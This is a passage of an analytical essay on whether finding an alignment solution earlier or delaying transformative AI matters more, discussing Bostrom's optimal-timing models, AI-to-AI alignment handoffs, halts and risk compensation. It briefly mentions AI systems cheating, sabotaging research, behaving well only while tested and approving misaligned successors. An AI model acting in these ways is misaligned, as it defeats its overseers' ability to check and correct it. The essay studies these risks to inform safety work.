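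Carlsmith has a good reply to part of this. People could have AI systems do a huge amount of research that is easy to check, and use it to get better at checking everything else. Companies will also want to solve these checking problems to automate other work. This might be enough if people have several years to do it. Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote of the company in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

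### Work that more researchers can't speed up

Some research, especially theory, has what Ord calls serial depth. It can take a researcher years to find the right concept, and others can't build on it until then. Fields have sometimes had to wait for a new generation that had learned the old concepts well enough to see their flaws and was young enough to replace them.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual models of AI progress overlook limits on how much research can be done in parallel. He imagines a factory that makes robots. It can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it brings in, because they have to find, install and test one round of improvements before they can start on the next. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy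 can begin with everything the others know. But copies of one model also tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

AI systems can shorten a sequence of research steps by thinking faster, but this doesn't make every experiment faster. Suppose an alignment solution takes ten steps, one after another, and each takes people 18 months of thinking and six months of experiments, for a total of 20 years. AI researchers who think 50 times as fast would cut the thinking from 15 years to under four months, but the experiments would still take five years. If the solution is needed by 2055 and these researchers first become available in 2053, they can finish only three steps in time. People would have to start by 2039 to finish the other seven before 2053.

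If the ten steps needed no experiments, the AI researchers could finish them all in less than five months. So pure theory might be easier to postpone than its long sequence of steps suggests, unless people have to check each step.

### A short window

The time between the first AI systems that can do good research and the first dangerous systems might be much less than two years. In six months, the AI systems in the earlier calculation would do only about 1,200 working years of research, a twentieth of what people had done since 2030. Most of the available research would then be early human work. Cook and Corlouer guess that their "fire alarm" before AGI would also last six months.

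Alignment research may gain less from automation than research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's agents could try so many methods because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a system works for days, and researchers will need many long runs to study those. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to start improving much faster within a year or two because it will automate AI research. He also thinks people can't yet count on any of the proposed ways to stop models from cheating.

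The extra effort it takes to make a system safe, which researchers sometimes call a "safety tax", also changes as AI improves. It may be fairly low for the first systems about as capable as people, which would struggle to take over the world, and low again once the technology is mature and researchers understand how to align very capable systems. If so, it would peak in between, when systems are somewhat more capable than people. By then, AI might have automated most capabilities work, where progress is easier to measure, but much less safety work.

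If that is right, AI help would be most plentiful after the most dangerous period. Human work done years earlier would matter most at the start of that period, if it still applied. A new paradigm could also raise the tax again by making established methods obsolete, though general lessons about testing and supervising AI might remain useful.

### The handoff argument

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people first make sure they can trust one generation of AI systems that do research. That generation then helps to align a slightly more capable one, which helps to align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. If the plan succeeds, an early solution only has to work on the first systems that can align their successors, not on every later system.

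Chen and colleagues tried one step of this kind. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is encouraging, but the handoff was easy. The two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. People had chosen the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues measured success with the same score Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise.

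A long chain of handoffs would be riskier. If each generation has a 2% chance of approving a misaligned successor, the chance that this happens at least once in 20 generations is about 33%. Each generation would also have to be only slightly more capable than the last, since Engels and colleagues found that oversight often fails when the system is much more capable than its overseer.

In the running example, suppose that the systems of 2055 take over the work of aligning their successors after a year. This handoff would let people retire the 2030 method in 2056, when it might otherwise have to work on every new system until 2080 or later. But the method would still have to work in 2055 on a system that nobody could study in 2030. If it loses 7–12% of its relevance a year, only 5–17% is left by then, and a later handoff doesn't change that.

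AI-assisted research lowers the level of capability the method has to handle. That helps with human feedback, but not with the lie detector, which works on only one network.

AI assistance during the gap is more useful for this. Models in the 2030s might refit the lie detector to each new network and retest the whole method for a few dollars an hour. They would probably also find better methods, leaving little of the original by 2055. But a 25-year gap would suggest that AI systems had remained limited as researchers for a long time, because very good ones would probably have brought transformative AI sooner.

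### What can't wait for AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss which problems created by advanced AI can be left to aligned superintelligence. They would start now on problems that will arise before AI can help with them, and on problems where the opportunity to act will close. They would also start early on work with long delays, such as negotiating a treaty or training people.

The same test applies to different parts of alignment. Finding the best data to reduce sycophancy in a particular model can probably wait, because AI already does this well. But people need to learn how to tell whether an AI is sabotaging its research before they rely on it. Training people to evaluate research done by AI also has to start years ahead.

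Early work can also make AI useful sooner, for instance by collecting good data or turning vague problems into well-defined questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months could matter a lot. In the earlier calculation, lengthening the window from six months to a year would increase the AI systems' research from about 1,200 working years to 7,500.

Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, since agents can't work on a failure that nobody can measure. But tests go out of date too. They become too easy as models improve, and a test written for a chatbot in 2030 might make no sense for a system in 2055. Knowing how to write a test that a clever system can't cheat on would probably stay useful longer than any particular test.

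## Is a later arrival worth more than an earlier solution?

Alignment researchers try to bring the solution date forward, and people who call for slower AI development try to push the arrival date back. A short derivation, which comes from no published source, shows when a year of one is worth as much as a year of the other. Suppose the chance of a good outcome depends only on the gap:

chance of success = f(arrival date − solution date)

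In the running example, researchers find the method in 2030 and the system arrives in 2055, a gap of 25 years. Finding the method a year earlier or delaying the system by a year would make the gap 26 years, so the chance of success is f(26) either way. The two changes are also equivalent when the solution comes too late. If the system arrives in 2030 and the solution is found in 2031, either an earlier solution or a later arrival, by one year, would bring the solution just in time.

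Any difference in value between a later arrival and an earlier solution must come from what the formula leaves out. During a delay, people die whom the technology might have saved, and another catastrophe may happen before it arrives. But researchers who wait can study more advanced systems. A delay can also change who builds the technology. Finally, delaying the technology may be much harder than finding a solution sooner, or much easier.

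### Before and after a solution exists

Delay is worth most while there is no solution. Suppose there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive without one, and that researchers have a 10% chance of finding one in any extra year. A year's delay then adds 0.6 × 10% = 6 percentage points to the chance that they find it in time, and a second year adds another 5.4. Finding the solution a year earlier would also add 6 points. If researchers are further away, with only a 2% chance each year, either change adds 1.2 points.

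Once a solution exists, delaying deployment by itself only gives the solution more time to lose relevance. If a method with an 80% chance of working lost relevance at 7–12% a year, its chance would fall to 71–75% after a year. The delay can still help if people use it to test the method or build it into their systems. If a year of testing removed half the remaining chance of failure, the method's chance would rise to 90%, but the same loss of relevance would reduce it to 80–84% by the end of the year. If AI development stopped during that year, the method would keep nearly all of the improvement.

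### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long it would be worth waiting for safer AI. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and measures them mainly in quality-adjusted years of life. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die of the disease without it.

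In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

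His second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share each year. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which they should stop waiting:

risk at launch = (death rate before − death rate after) / (death rate before + rate at which the risk falls)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 before launch and 1 in 1,400 afterwards. With these rates, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. The table gives some of the paper's waiting times.

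| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when research is fast, because the risk is soon low, and often short when research is slow, because waiting achieves little. It also depends on other assumptions. With a 50% risk and research that removes 1% of it a year, people who discount future years of life at 3% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should launch at once.

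These waiting times depend heavily on the death rate, and 2.5% a year is about three times too high for the near future. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people. People can still have an average of 40 years left at this lower rate, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. Putting 0.8% into his formula lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less than 11 because people would age while waiting. His finding that most delays should be short is therefore less secure than it appears from the table.

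Bostrom's life expectancies also let us compare a later arrival with an earlier solution. In the example where each adds six percentage points to a 40% chance of success, and assuming everyone dies if there is no solution, an earlier solution gives each living person 0.06 × 1,400 = 84 more expected years. A later arrival gives them the same 84 years plus the year of waiting, but some die during that year and miss their chance of a very long life. The average loss is 16 years per person at Bostrom's death rate and 5 at the actual one.

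| Yearly chance of finding a solution | Solution a year earlier | Arrival a year later, 2.5% death rate | Arrival a year later, 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84 years | 69 years | 80 years |
| 2% | 17 years | 3 years | 13 years |

For people alive today, an earlier solution is worth more than a later arrival in every case. The difference is small if researchers are close to a solution, but a later arrival is worth much less if they would achieve little in the extra year.

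### A year at the end

The calculation so far treats every year of research alike. Bostrom thinks a year is worth much more once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. In one version of his model, the risk falls at 5% a year before AGI, then at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after it arrives, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. On these figures, a 1.3-year pause once AGI exists removes nearly half the risk, while the same amount of time before AGI removes about 6%.

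He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could choose both when to build AGI and when to deploy it fully, speeding up would be best in some of his scenarios. In one, AGI is five years away by default and the risk starts at 20%. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

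The advice depends on the assumed rate of 70% a year. The pause would achieve much less if the solution required a long series of experiments, or if the system behaved well only while people were testing it. It would achieve more if researchers already had good tests, so some of the progress that Bostrom credits to the pause may depend on earlier work.

He also models a pause in which researchers run a series of safety tests, each of which fails with a probability equal to the system's remaining risk. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. This raises the expected value of the outcome by 0.06% to 3.6% in his eight scenarios. But the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

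### Who else should count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

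Readers on the forum LessWrong made similar criticisms of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the choice of moral view determines the answer, since valuing only the lifespans of existing people naturally justifies huge risks to extend them. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments act more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

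He notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. His view therefore treats a 90% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 90% of people, and leaves out that humanity would probably recover from the second.

Two other objections apply even if only living people matter. One reader thought AI could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it, which would lower the risk worth taking. Another complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause lengthens from 2.2 years to 7.4 if the death rate falls to 0.07% before launch.

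### Counting extinction instead of lifespans

Stephen McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), asked which arrival date for superintelligence would minimise existential risk, the chance of human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that alignment research would reduce this chance by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, solving alignment would take roughly 50 years.

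He then compared the gain from a year of research with the risks that a delay adds. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. He put them at only 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than that gain. If there were no other dangers, delaying superintelligence for 1,000 years would add only about 3% in risk.

Step risks come from a single dangerous transition, such as the invention of a new technology. McAleese found that step risks other than AI add up to about 8% this century, mostly from engineered pandemics and technologies nobody has foreseen. An aligned superintelligence might help people through these transitions if it came first. But spread evenly over a century, 8% is 0.08 points a year, far less than the one point a year he expects from alignment research. Hurrying would make sense only if another dangerous technology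 were close or alignment research were much slower than he guessed.

McAleese said his estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of ten. If research removed only 0.1 points a year, the gain would barely exceed the added risk. He also noted that computing power could become so cheap during a delay that small groups without safety teams could build a superintelligence.

On his main estimates, a later arrival is worth almost as much as an earlier solution, because a year's delay gains one point and loses less than a tenth of one. Applying Bostrom's measure to the same figures gives a different answer. At a death rate of 2.5%, each living person loses about three expected years from a year's delay, but at 0.8% they gain about nine. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore also favour waiting.

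### The case for a long halt

MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Soares argue for a far longer delay in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom reports that they think superintelligence is almost certain to end in disaster. They want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help build it safely. McAleese also thought the prospect of more intelligent people might be a reason to delay, because they would probably speed up alignment research more than they would speed up AI development.

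Even Bostrom's model supports a long wait if one accepts a very pessimistic estimate of the risk. With an initial risk of 99%, the best choice in the model is never to launch if research doesn't reduce the risk, and to wait 35 years if research removes 1% of it each year. After those 35 years the risk would still be about 69%, but launching would be the best choice in the model because most people would otherwise die before the risk fell much further. Someone who wants humanity to survive would keep waiting for it to fall.

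At the present death rate, about two billion people would die during a 35-year halt, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. An earlier solution would avoid most of those deaths, so even supporters of a halt have reason to want alignment research to continue during it.

A ban that covered research on algorithms would also help keep the 2030 method relevant, because nobody would be inventing new kinds of system. If governments banned only large training runs, hardware and algorithms could keep improving, and AI might advance very suddenly when the ban ended. The models people trusted could then be too weak to oversee the new ones. Bostrom adds that a halt might become permanent, and that enforcing it worldwide could push governments towards totalitarian control.

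### Would an early solution bring arrival forward?

The opening derivation also assumes that moving the solution date doesn't change the arrival date. If a solution found a year earlier leads developers to deploy six months sooner, the gap grows by only six months. If they deploy a full year sooner, the gap doesn't grow.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how an alignment discovery could leave later AI systems no safer. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems, though not all, and every company learns about it. A company can use the discovery to make its planned system safer, or to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If its rivals choose power, it has a strong incentive to do the same. A few years later, the systems in use could be just as dangerous as before. Economists call this risk compensation,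 which also occurs when drivers take more chances because they are wearing seatbelts.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race between two states. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both. States learn as the race goes on, so waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival a chance to win.

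In one example, the two states are only moderately hostile. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back, and above 20% the leader waits as well. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy and make a disaster more likely overall. Further safety improvements would then make a disaster less likely, because both states would already be taking the greatest risk they could.

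The percentages come from parameters chosen for illustration, so they are not estimates for AI. Safety research has less room to make hostile states reckless, because they are more willing to deploy a dangerous technology anyway. The same is true of companies that already build the most powerful systems they can. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice, because that result requires quite restrictive assumptions. Competition is more likely to offset part of the benefit.

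The value of a later arrival depends on how good the solution is. If the solution works, deploying AI earlier saves people who would have died waiting. Earlier deployment is dangerous when developers put too much trust in a partial solution, such as a lie detector that reliably catches only simple lies.

The answer also depends on why arrival is late. If nobody knows how to build transformative AI before 2055, an alignment method found in 2030 probably won't change the date much, because it doesn't remove the technical obstacle. It might bring in some money by making AI products more useful, as human feedback did. But if governments had halted development until someone solved alignment, the solution would give them a reason to restart, and systems might arrive in 2032 instead of 2055. A gap of decades between solution and deployment is therefore most likely when the obstacle is technical,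 or when a halt continues for other reasons.

### The calls to slow down

By late 2026 Amodei, Christiano, Ord and the AI Futures Project all favoured some kind of slowdown or halt. Häggström had earlier criticised Amodei for the opposite attitude, after Amodei ended his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with "We have no time to lose."

A slowdown of a year or two would be valuable if researchers were close to a solution. If they had a 10% chance of finding one each year, two extra years would add about 11 percentage points in the earlier example, but if they had a 2% chance, the extra years would add only slightly more than two. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that the lower figure may be closer to the truth. In that case, it makes more sense to pause until alignment is much better, as Christiano wants, than to pause for a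 fixed time.

It would also be hard for one company to provide so much time. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most. For a longer pause, the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. He warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would do more good.

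More research also has costs, but it doesn't require such an agreement. If a solution takes 10,000 working years and 1,000 people are working on it, they will finish in ten years. Adding 111 people at the start would let them finish a year earlier, if the work could be divided among them. If most of the steps have to be done in order, extra people would save much less time, and a delay might be the only way to gain a year.

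The 2026 calls for a slowdown are mainly a response to the prospect that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, before there is any solution. If transformative AI isn't due until 2055, a slowdown now would do little for a method found in 2030. A two-year delay would reduce the method's relevance from 5–17% to about 4–15%, unless people used the time to adapt it to the new system.
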